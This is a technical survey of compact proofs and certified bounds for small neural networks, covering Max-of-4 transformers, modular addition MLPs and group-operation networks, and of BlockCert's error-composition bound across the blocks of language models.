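A simplified version of the argument fixes the maximum, the query and a rival answer. Let vₜ be the amount by which attending to token t favours the rival over the correct answer, and let wₜ be the token's weight before softmax divides by the total. Leaving aside position and the direct path, the correct answer beats the rival when the weighted average Σvₜwₜ / Σwₜ is negative. The denominator is always positive, so only the sign of Σvₜwₜ matters. Each token contributes its own term to this sum. Replacing all the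 free tokens with the one whose term is largest therefore produces a pure sequence without lowering the sum, so the replacement cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. Including the direct path does not change this, because it adds the same amount to every vₜ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maximum has weight 100 and v = −20, which gives a term of −2,000. Token A has weight 30 and v = 30, for a term of 900, and token B has weight 10 and v = 40, for a term of 400. A sequence with one of each has a sum of −700, so the network is right. Replacing B with a second A raises the sum to −200. The network is still right in this worse case, which proves that it is right on the mixed sequence too. A is worse than B because it receives more attention, even though B favours the rival more strongly.

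The proof is "cubic" because it checks a case for each choice of maximum, query and third token, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The program counts how many values of the third token pass and certifies all combinations of those values at once, leaving out every sequence that contains a failing value. For example, suppose the maximum is 50, the query is 20, and two of the other three positions hold tokens below 50. If 48 of the 50 possible values pass, the proof certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences.

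The program also assumes the worst order of the tokens. To save time, it lets the direct path and the head favour different wrong answers, although a single wrong answer would have to beat the correct one for the network to make an error. The cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 95.3% with 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force. The network gets nearly all the sequences that the proof fails to certify right.

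### Avoiding the cube

A cubic proof takes little compute for a vocabulary of 64 tokens, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would have more than 10¹⁴ triples of tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore designed 100 further strategies that never loop over triples. These strategies rely on more of the mechanistic interpretation, because the simplest ways of avoiding the loop can give vacuous bounds.

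One way to reduce the computation is to treat all tokens far enough below the maximum alike. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, attending to the maximum usually favours the right answer over every rival by at least 7. Attending to another token can favour a rival by about 43 in a typical worst case. A token one below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's weight, so its effect is about 13, enough to change the answer. The effect falls to about 1.1 at three below and 0.3 at four below. Beyond a small gap, it hardly matters which token is present, so the program can assume the most harmful one.

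The program treats every sequence with a smaller token inside the gap as an error. For example, if the maximum is 50 and the gap is 3, the smaller tokens must be at most 47, which excludes about 12% of the sequences that have three tokens below 50. Finding the best gap for each case takes a lot of computation, but the proof doesn't include that search. It only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

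The program must also combine tables without looping over all three of their variables. The direct path's effect depends on the query and the rival answer, while the head's effect depends mostly on the rival and the maximum. Adding each table's worst entry is fast, but it may pair the head's effect on one rival with the direct path's effect on another.

The "mean+diff" trick reduces this error. In an invented example with a fixed maximum, two rivals and two possible queries, each entry is a contribution to the correct answer's lead.

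| Contribution to the lead | Over rival A | Over rival B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 5 |
| Direct path, first query | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Direct path, second query | 1.2 | −2.6 |
| Direct path, average | 1.1 | −2.8 |

The smallest true lead is 2.0. Adding the worst head entry to the worst direct-path entry gives 1 − 3 = −2, so this method fails to certify the answer. The trick first adds the direct path's average to the head's entry for the same rival, which gives 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. It then takes the smaller sum and subtracts 0.2, the largest amount by which any direct-path entry falls below its average. This gives a bound of 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9, which is 0.1 below the smallest true lead.

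The bound holds for any tables, but it is tight only if the direct path varies little across queries. The interpretation suggests that the variation is small, since the direct path mostly adds a bias towards larger answers that hardly depends on the query. The trick raises the basic sub-cubic proof's average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about 2²¹ (two million) operations in either case.

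### Using the rank-one structure

The 70.2% proof still requires multiplying out the whole QK table. Other strategies avoid this by using the rank-one structure directly. The QK table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separate the largest one or two components from each, which splits the product into 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain a rank-one factor and take little computation to evaluate exactly. The last term is the product of the four remainders, which looks like noise, and the proof needs only a bound on it.

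Softmax gives the same weights if every score in a row rises by the same amount, so what matters is how far two entries in one row of this error matrix can differ. The "max row-diff" trick bounds that difference for a product AB without computing the product:

maxᵣ,ᵢ,ⱼ [(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ] ≤ maxᵣ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · maxᵢ,ⱼ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

The bound is the sum of the spreads of B's rows, each weighted by the size of the corresponding entry in a row of A. Suppose A is the single row (1, −2) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (1, 1.5). The spreads are 1 and 0.5, so the bound is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. A bound based only on the sizes of the entries would place each entry of the product between −9 and 9, allowing a difference of 18. The product is actually (3, 3), with a difference of 0. The method amounts to interval arithmetic on differences. It removes any offset shared by a whole row of B, but it treats the rows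 as independent and so does not account for the cancellation between them in this example.

For the closely studied network, the true largest difference in the error matrix is 1.85. The trick gives an upper bound of 7.94, or 5.67 after removing two components from all four matrices, while the bound from the error matrix's largest singular value is 10.7. Raising a token by 1 adds about 7 to its score in the same units, so an error of 10.7 could reverse the head's typical preference for a token over the one just below it, but an error of 5.67 could not.

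The best proofs with a low-rank QK table give an average accuracy bound of 67.5%, slightly below the 70.2% from the full table. Using singular values alone for the QK table lowers the average to 28.4%. Using them alone for the direct path gives a bound of 0.00034%, which certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
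| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic, full tables | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| QK without multiplying any of its matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

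The bound in the last row is so low because worst-case errors compound across the four matrices. At this size, the low-rank QK proof takes at least as much computation as the full-table proof. It should take less with a larger vocabulary, but only in the QK part of the calculation. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit, so every strategy still requires computing the full OV table. They attribute this to a gap in their understanding of how the network copies 64 different tokens through only 32 dimensions.

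### Does more understanding give a better proof?

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that must be taken directly from the network instead of derived from a known structure. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the three large tables and the two small ones, which contain 12,800 numbers, or roughly 2¹⁴.

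Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. But most of the reduction comes from splitting the network into paths, which follows from the architecture and requires no study of the trained weights. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions and the proof length both vary too little to support much of a conclusion. A low number of unexplained dimensions also doesn't necessarily mean that the proof compresses the network. The cubic proof's tables contain 12,800 numbers, more than the network's 8,320 weights.

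Among proofs of the same length, more accurate interpretations also tended to give tighter bounds. The measure of accuracy was the ratio of the QK table's largest singular value to its second largest, since a higher ratio means that the table is closer to rank one. The trend was clearest in the group of proofs that bounds the error through singular values, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks (R² = 0.41). For other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, the figure ranged from 22% to 42%.

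The effect is also small. On the fitted line, a network whose ratio is one standard deviation higher has a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher, as a share of its true accuracy. Some relation is unsurprising, because the smaller singular values help determine the error bound in these proofs. The result is weak support for using proofs to grade interpretations in general, because it concerns one component of near-identical networks trained on one task.

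Across different strategies, by contrast, proofs that use more of the interpretation have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Shorter proofs need more of the interpretation, but they also discard more detail about the network. Understanding the network recovers some of the lost tightness, as in the mean+diff trick, but not all of it. A fair comparison of two interpretations therefore has to consider both the bound and the length of the proof.

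### Longer sequences

The researchers applied the same strategies to 604 more networks, including some that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Brute force was no longer possible for these, so they estimated the true accuracies by sampling.

| Tokens in the sequence | Operations for brute force | Estimated accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
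| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For 20 tokens, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. This is the strongest result in the study because it gives a useful bound for a set of inputs too large to check one by one.

How the proofs count sequences probably explains part of the decline with length. If a fraction p of the possible values passes, the certified share of sequences with c free tokens is pᶜ. With p = 0.99, this is about 98% for two free tokens and 83% for 18.

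Sequence length is also easier to scale, because longer sequences multiply the possible inputs without complicating the mechanism. Doubling the vocabulary to 128 for the ten-token task lowered the cubic bound to 88.2%, and all these networks have only one layer and one head.

### How far these proofs are hybrid

These proofs combine an interpretation with bounds computed without an off-the-shelf verifier. Gross and colleagues worked out the worst cases by hand and proved that they are the worst for all networks of this design, so the program only has to insert the trained weights into those cases. They say they "optimize by hand", whereas an ordinary convex optimiser searches for the worst case while it runs. A network with a different design would need new theorems, although they expect the convexity argument to extend to other tasks that retrieve one item from a list.

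"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" contrasts its approach with most earlier work on neural network verification, which proves local robustness using strategies drawn from the architecture alone. Its theorems concern global performance, and their proofs rely on knowledge of the trained weights. The paper compares the method to interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides the proof and a computer checks the steps. Here, though, the computer does only the numerical part. The general arguments are ordinary written mathematics, and the paper only sketches the one for the sub-cubic program.

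The global theorem provides more than an average because the program certifies specific groups of sequences. Reweighting these groups gives a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs, though the bound may be loose if the new distribution favours sequences that the proof handled poorly.

The theorems of Gross and colleagues, like those behind most verifiers, ignore rounding. They expected that existing formal methods could bound its effect but left this for later work. They did not run a standard verifier on the same task, so their results show how much they gained over brute force, but not how much the interpretation adds to what automatic bounds and case splitting could achieve alone.

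### What followed

Gross has continued to present proofs as a test of interpretability. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, describes his agenda as checking whether interpretability helps to prove things worth knowing about a model. Louis Jaburi, who wrote the final proof of the theorem behind the cubic bound, gave a talk on the work in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an online series about AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

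The proofs confirmed some details, such as how little the direct path depends on the query, but Gross and colleagues say they led to no qualitatively new insights. The researchers planned to extend the method next to a one-layer transformer with a ReLU MLP, trained on modular addition.

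## Replacing a nonlinear layer with an integral and bounding the error

The Max-of-4 network has no MLP, so Gross and colleagues could reduce each of its paths to a small table. Most transformers have MLP layers, which apply a ReLU to every neuron between two matrix multiplications. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compress one such layer by treating the sum over its neurons as an approximation to an integral with a known value. The integral is the main term, and the approximation error is the residual.

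ReLUs make compression harder. A chain of k linear maps, each an m-by-m matrix, multiplies out to a single matrix with m² entries. With ReLUs between the maps, the matrices no longer combine, and describing the chain takes all km² entries. We also can't tabulate each token's effect separately. If a neuron receives one number from token a and another from token b, their sum determines whether it is active, so the effect of a depends on b.

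### Adding on a circle

All four authors had worked on the Max-of-4 proofs. Their new networks read two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and output a + b modulo 59, the remainder after division by 59. Each network is a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. The researchers fixed the attention weights at ½, so the MLP is the only nonlinear step.

The network Yip and colleagues studied most closely is right on all 3,481 input pairs. Running its MLP on all of them takes about 456 million multiplications, although the layer has only about 131,000 weights. They wanted a bound they could compute in time that grows no faster than the number of weights.

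Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described the network's algorithm in 2023 and named it "pizza". The algorithm places each number on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, the number a sits at angle ka, where k = 12 × 2π/59, so adding 59 to a gives the same point. Attention averages the points for a and b. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

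The MLP then has to double the angle to k(a + b). The output layer gives each answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, but this didn't show how the neurons double the angle.

### The neurons as sample points

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one of four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 or 22. Each neuron also has an input phase φᵢ, an angle that determines which directions on the circle activate it. Its output phase is almost exactly 2φᵢ, and the input phases in each group lie fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for the whole group, the neurons at one frequency add the following to the score of answer c:

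Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ).

This is how one estimates an integral numerically. The neurons are sample points, and each weight wᵢ gives the width of a rectangle under the curve. With ever more neurons, evenly spread, the sum would approach

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π.

To check this value, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ and D = k(a + b − c). The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − D), and the second factor expands to cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine part integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is even in θ and sin 2θ is odd. The cosine part gives cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, and that integral equals 2/3. The MLP therefore produces the right score without any neuron computing a doubled angle.

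Yip and colleagues expect the same approach to work for other layers that meet three conditions. A single variable must order the neurons, their weights must match the gaps between neighbours, and their contributions must change smoothly along that order. Finding that variable by hand took a lot of work even for the layer they studied.

### Bounding the integration error

A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input: ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2. The v/2 part is linear, so a table can store its effect exactly, and its integral is zero. Yip and colleagues therefore bound only the part with the absolute value, whose integrand, without the factor ½, is

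h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ).

The slope of h is at most 2 in absolute value. With u = k(a + b)/2 + φ and v = kc + 2φ, the slope is ±sin u cos v − 2|cos u| sin v. Any expression of the form A cos v + B sin v is at most √(A² + B²) in absolute value. Here that bound is √(sin²u + 4cos²u), which is at most 2.

The proof sorts the neurons by phase and lays their rectangles side by side from −π to π, with widths measured from the weights. Neuron i's rectangle has height h(φᵢ). At a point x in its base, the true curve differs from this height by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. If φᵢ lies inside the base, at distances p and q from its ends, the total error over the base is at most p² + q². If φᵢ lies outside, with the nearer end at distance p and the farther at q, the total error is at most q² − p². The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases, so checking the reported bounds requires seeing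 which version the code uses.

None of these quantities depends on a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons gives a bound for every input. A second sum, Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, accounts for the small differences between the actual output phases ψᵢ and 2φᵢ.

Yip and colleagues divide the bound by the average size of the integral, which is about 0.85. A ratio of 1 is no better than replacing the layer's output with zero, so they call any ratio below 1 non-vacuous. Because h repeats every half-turn, they also overlay the two halves of the circle and use narrower rectangles, which lowers the ratio at frequency 12 from about 0.86 to 0.70.

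| Error relative to the average integral | Frequency 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Proven bound without splitting the ReLU | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The last row follows from an appendix that applies the method to the whole ReLU. The linear part increases the possible error without changing the integral, so the bound for frequency 12 becomes vacuous. As with the cancelling neurons earlier, rewriting the expression before bounding it gives a tighter bound.

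The proven bounds are still 11 to 16 times the true errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of numerical integration. They would like to centre each rectangle on its own phase, which would make some rectangles overlap and leave gaps between others. An overlap would partly cancel an adjacent gap, but they don't know how to compute this effect efficiently. Laying the rectangles side by side instead can shift the centre of a rectangle away from its phase.

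At frequency 12, the average gap between phases is 0.054. A rectangle of that width adds about 0.0015 to the bound if it is centred on its phase, but about 0.0083, nearly six times as much, if its nearer end is 0.05 away from the phase. Before the overlay, the actual rectangles at this frequency give a relative bound of about 0.7, whereas perfectly even spacing would give about 0.2.

The pattern also appears in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, the main input frequency of every neuron not dominated by a constant term matched its main output frequency. The measured errors were all below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks. For those frequencies, the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the integral's average size.

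### From the layer to the answer

These results don't prove that the network adds correctly. At a single frequency, the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/59) against a maximum of 1, a gap of only 0.6%, so a relative error of 0.5, or even 0.05, could easily put a wrong answer first. Combining frequencies separates the answers much better, because a wrong answer that scores near the maximum at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. A proof of accuracy would have to use this combined margin and bound everything that the integral leaves out, including the biases and the path that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues describe how this might be done but leave it for later work.

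The main term leaves out a component that helps the network. The main term includes the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so it is weak whenever a − b makes that factor nearly zero. When fitted to the network's actual scores, the formula with this factor explains 86% of their variation, while cos(k(a + b − c)) alone explains 98%. Most neurons also have a smaller component at twice their main frequency, which contributes a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)). This term favours the right answer where the main term is weakest. A pessimal ablation would count this component as a possible source of error, so a tight accuracy proof would probably need to include it in the main term.

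*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds idealised ReLU networks for modular addition from cosine or square waves with random phases, and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This supports the idea that a network with many scattered phases can compute modular addition. The result does not bound how far a trained network of 512 neurons departs from the ideal, which is the residual that a hybrid proof has to bound.

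### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) obtains accuracy bounds for networks with a ReLU layer. The networks' task generalises modular addition to groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation is associative, an identity element leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse. The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network must output xy, the result of applying y and then x.

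The networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds one number that depends on x to one that depends on y, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by a weight for each possible answer z.

Two earlier teams disagreed about how such networks work. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that they use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed.

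For S₅, the simplest circuit of this kind attaches a number to each of five places and has one neuron for each pair of places (i, j). Neuron (i, j) subtracts ReLU(p − q) from the score of every answer z that sends place j to place i, where p is the number at the place that x sends to i, and q is the number at the place that y sends j to. If z is the right answer, these two places are the same, so the neuron subtracts zero.

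Suppose the places are numbered 1 to 5 and a wrong answer z mixes up places 4 and 1. One neuron adds a penalty of 4 − 1 = 3, and the other adds ReLU(1 − 4) = 0, so z scores 3 below the right answer. The penalty depends only on how z mixes up the places, so the right answer beats the closest wrong answer by the same amount for every x and y.

Wu and colleagues state the general version using vectors. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their product. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that these matrices permute. In the example, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A trained network contains several such circuits, some with larger ρ-sets.

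### The verifier and its results

The proof uses the margin condition directly. Wu and colleagues wrote a program they call a verifier, which takes the trained weights and a label for each neuron identifying its ρ-set. It checks that the labels describe valid ρ-sets and builds an idealised network that follows the circuit exactly. This network is the main term. Its margin is the same on every input, so one run is enough to find it.

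The residual is the difference between the real and idealised scores. For each pair (x, y), the program computes the difference exactly for the right answer and bounds it for all the others at once. If U and Ũ are the real and idealised output weights, and n and ñ the neurons' activations, the scores of any answer differ by at most

‖U − Ũ‖ ‖n‖ + ‖Ũ‖ ‖n − ñ‖ + the largest difference in the biases.

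Here ‖n‖ is the length of the activation vector, and ‖U‖ is the length of the longest weight vector for any answer. The bound uses only lengths, so it ignores any cancellation between neurons. The certified accuracy is the share of pairs on which the idealised margin exceeds the residual bound. Wrong labels can lower this figure, even to zero, but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

Unlike the integral bound, this program still visits all 14,400 pairs. It saves time by not computing all 120 scores for each pair. In theory the saving grows with the size of the group, but for S₅ the program is only about three times faster than brute force, taking 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the search for the labels, which involves a fragile clustering step. Wu and colleagues ran that step several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

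| Proof, on networks trained on S₅ | Networks | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100 | 100% |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, networks that fit the explanation | 55 | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 100 | 0% |

Few of the 100 networks had bounds near the average of 50.4%. The program certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave a bound of 0% for roughly half. An attempt to bound the cross-entropy loss, which also measures the network's confidence, produced no meaningful results.

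### What the failed bounds showed

The failures led Wu and colleagues to re-examine the networks, and they found that 45 departed from the proposed circuit. Some attached different numbers to the places in different neurons, so the penalties no longer depended only on the mix-up. These networks also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

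The averages in the table imply that the bounds for these 45 networks were almost all zero, even though brute force shows that the networks are accurate. This agreement is partly built in, because the program checks for the same properties before it computes a bound. Even so, all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, and only the failed proofs revealed that about half of them combined those neurons in a way nobody had explained.

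The explanation fits other groups less often. Wu and colleagues found departures from it in 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They still obtained useful bounds for some networks for each group.

The coset proof failed for a different reason. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the bound on the residual was far larger than those margins. According to the coset account, each neuron responds the same way to every member of a block. This constrains the input weights but leaves much of the rest unspecified, and the verifier had to use the worst case for everything unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so the 0% result doesn't refute the account.

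Experiments that alter a network's activations or weights have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with several such tests. For example, swapping the two sets of input weights ruined accuracy, and replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53, and all the results went in the same direction. But these networks cannot use cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have counted strongly against it.

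### Bounds as a test of explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, place these proofs in a wider theory of what makes an explanation good, based on a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Compact proofs measure two of them, accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the computation needed to check the proof. A better explanation should give a tighter bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less.

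By this standard, ρ-sets do better than cosets on S₅. Both programs' running times grow with the number of neurons times the square of the group's size, but only the ρ-set program gives useful bounds. However, the comparison depends on how one measures simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice of measure an open question. Checking time leaves out the effort of finding the labels and depends partly on how well the program is written. Jaburi also co-authored the group-operation study, so this assessment of the method is not independent.

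When an explanation specifies nearly all the weights, as the ρ-set account does, a tight bound is good evidence for it, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to match the weights so closely. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because either the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or the inequality used to bound the residual is too crude.

Measuring the residual directly can help show whether a loose bound comes from the inequality or from a wrong explanation. In the modular addition network, running the network on every input showed a true error of at most 5%, so the loose bounds came from the inequality. In the networks that departed from the ρ-set circuit, inspecting the weights showed that the explanation was wrong. For a model with too many inputs to enumerate, a large residual on a sample of inputs would count against the explanation, while a small one would suggest that the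 inequality is loose.

### Later work

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds from these proofs for much larger models, whose features overlap and add noise. They list a forthcoming 2025 paper by Jaburi, Gross and two colleagues, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, which is meant as a step towards larger models. As the title indicates, it changes the network to fit the explanation, which could shrink the residual instead of improving the inequality that bounds it. Any resulting theorem would apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

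Writing a new proof for each kind of model and task is laborious. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to reduce this work by building the proof from features that a second network learns automatically, but the resulting bounds are still vacuous for a whole model.

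## Bounding residuals automatically and adding them up across layers

Yip, Wu and their colleagues derived their residual bounds by hand for networks with one ReLU layer. For a deeper model, one could bound each layer's residual separately, using an automatic tool where possible, and add up the results. Ladner and Althoff did the bounding step for single layers of GPT-2. Adding up the results requires a rule for how an error in one layer grows in later layers.

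### The composition bound

Suppose a network applies n blocks B₁, …, Bₙ in order, and we replace each block Bᵢ with a simpler block Gᵢ. Let xᵢ be the activations after i blocks of the original network and yᵢ the activations after i blocks of the replacement. Both networks receive the same input, so x₀ = y₀.

The bound needs two numbers for each block. The error eᵢ is the largest distance between Gᵢ(x) and Bᵢ(x) when both blocks receive the same x. The Lipschitz constant Lᵢ is the largest factor by which Gᵢ can magnify the distance between two inputs. After block i, the two networks differ because the blocks differ and because the blocks' inputs already differed. Adding and subtracting Gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) separates these effects:

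‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − Gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖Gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − Bᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)‖ ≤ Lᵢ‖yᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₋₁‖ + eᵢ.

The distance is therefore at most e₁ after one block, L₂e₁ + e₂ after two and L₃L₂e₁ + L₃e₂ + e₃ after three. In general, each block's error gets multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later blocks:

‖yₙ − xₙ‖ ≤ Σᵢ eᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Lₙ.

Take 12 blocks, as in GPT-2 small, each with an error of 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant of every block | Bound on the total error |
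|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |

When every constant is 2, the first block's error grows by a factor of 2¹¹ = 2,048 and contributes about half of the total. To bring the total back to 0.12, every block's error would have to be below 0.00003.

Nobody can prove a better bound from these numbers alone. If every block doubles a single number and every replacement doubles it and then adds 0.01, the final error is 40.95, which equals the formula's bound.

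Small Lipschitz constants are hard to prove for transformer blocks. A block computes h(x) from its input x and adds the two, so its output is x + h(x). If h has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the whole block is 1 + K, which is never below 1.

The derivation uses the errors only at activations that the original network produces, and it uses the Lipschitz constants of the replacements. Using the replacements' constants could help an interpretation, because the sensitivity of a simple formula is often easier to bound than that of a trained block. These constants need to hold only in a region that contains both networks' activations and the straight line between them. A verifier can usually find a smaller constant for a smaller region, but the proof must then show that the replacement network's activations stay inside it.

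### What BlockCert extracts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) combines this bound with measurements on pretrained language models. For each block, it saves the attention and MLP weights, the normalisation parameters and the attention mask in a standard format that a small Python program can run. Andric calls the saved block a surrogate.

In all the reported experiments, the surrogate copies the original block's weights. BlockCert takes the masks and positional tables from one recorded run, and Andric did no fitting or pruning. The errors come only from numerical differences between two programs running the same calculation. The surrogate is a trivial interpretation whose main term is the whole block, so its small error does not indicate how accurate a real simplification would be. Andric acknowledges that the format makes a block's computation explicit but not understandable.

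Each surrogate comes with a certificate, a file that records how closely it matches the block on a set of prompts. BlockCert gives both the same recorded activations and measures the length of the difference between their outputs at each token. The certificate lists the largest and average errors, along with three measures of coverage:

- Activation coverage is the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01.
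- Path coverage is the share of tokens on which discrete choices, such as the attention mask, match.
- Loss coverage is the share of the original model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss changes by at most 0.001 when the surrogate replaces the block.

The certificate also describes the prompts and thresholds, and includes cryptographic hashes that reveal any change to the files. Anyone with the files can run a separate program to check the hashes and recompute the measurements.

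In most of the experiments, a block counts as certified if its activation coverage is at least 94% and its loss coverage at least 90%. Up to 6% of the tokens can therefore have errors of any size. This is a much weaker use of "certified" than in neural network verification, where one exception would refute the claim.

For the first block of GPT-2 small, the average error on two prompts was about 0.0000002. Andric then applied BlockCert to all 22 blocks of the language model TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, using four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and a more varied set of ten "stress" prompts (251 tokens). Average activation coverage ranged from 94.5%, in block 15, to 100%. Most of block 15's error fell on a few tokens in a prompt containing safety-related phrases. Three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B also met the thresholds.

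Andric also put surrogates back into TinyLlama to see how the errors accumulate. Replacing selected blocks changed the activations by at most 2.13 at any layer and token. In another test, which replaced every block, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed within 0.00006 of the original's. Close agreement is unsurprising when the surrogates use the original weights.

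### What BlockCert proves and what it measures

Andric proved the composition bound in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem assumes that the errors and Lipschitz constants hold for every possible activation. The Lean proof shows that the bound follows from those assumptions, but not that TinyLlama satisfies them. Andric acknowledges this, calling the certificates empirical and the global bound conditional.

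| Ingredient | Source | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Composition bound | Proof checked by Lean | Any blocks that satisfy the assumptions |
| Errors of the surrogates | Measurement | Tokens in the recorded prompts |
| Lipschitz constants of five MLPs | Automatic bound propagation | A ball of radius 1 for each MLP |
| Lipschitz constants of attention | Calculation from the weights | Depends on the size of the activations |
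| Constants of at most 1, for the simple sum of errors | Assumption | No proof for these models |

Andric used auto-LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, to bound the MLP's Lipschitz constant in five of TinyLlama's blocks. This is the study's only use of a verification tool, and it bounds how much an MLP can magnify an error, but not the residual between a block and its surrogate. Ladner and Althoff prove error bounds for single layers but don't add them up across layers. BlockCert proves a rule for adding up errors across layers, but has only measured the errors themselves.

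The MLP constants ranged from about 1,100 to 1,900. Andric combined them with attention constants of 100 to 570, which gave between 160,000 and 600,000 for a whole block. The attention constants come from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, but attention also multiplies input-dependent quantities together, so its sensitivity depends on the size of the activations. The paper does not show how the calculation accounts for this.

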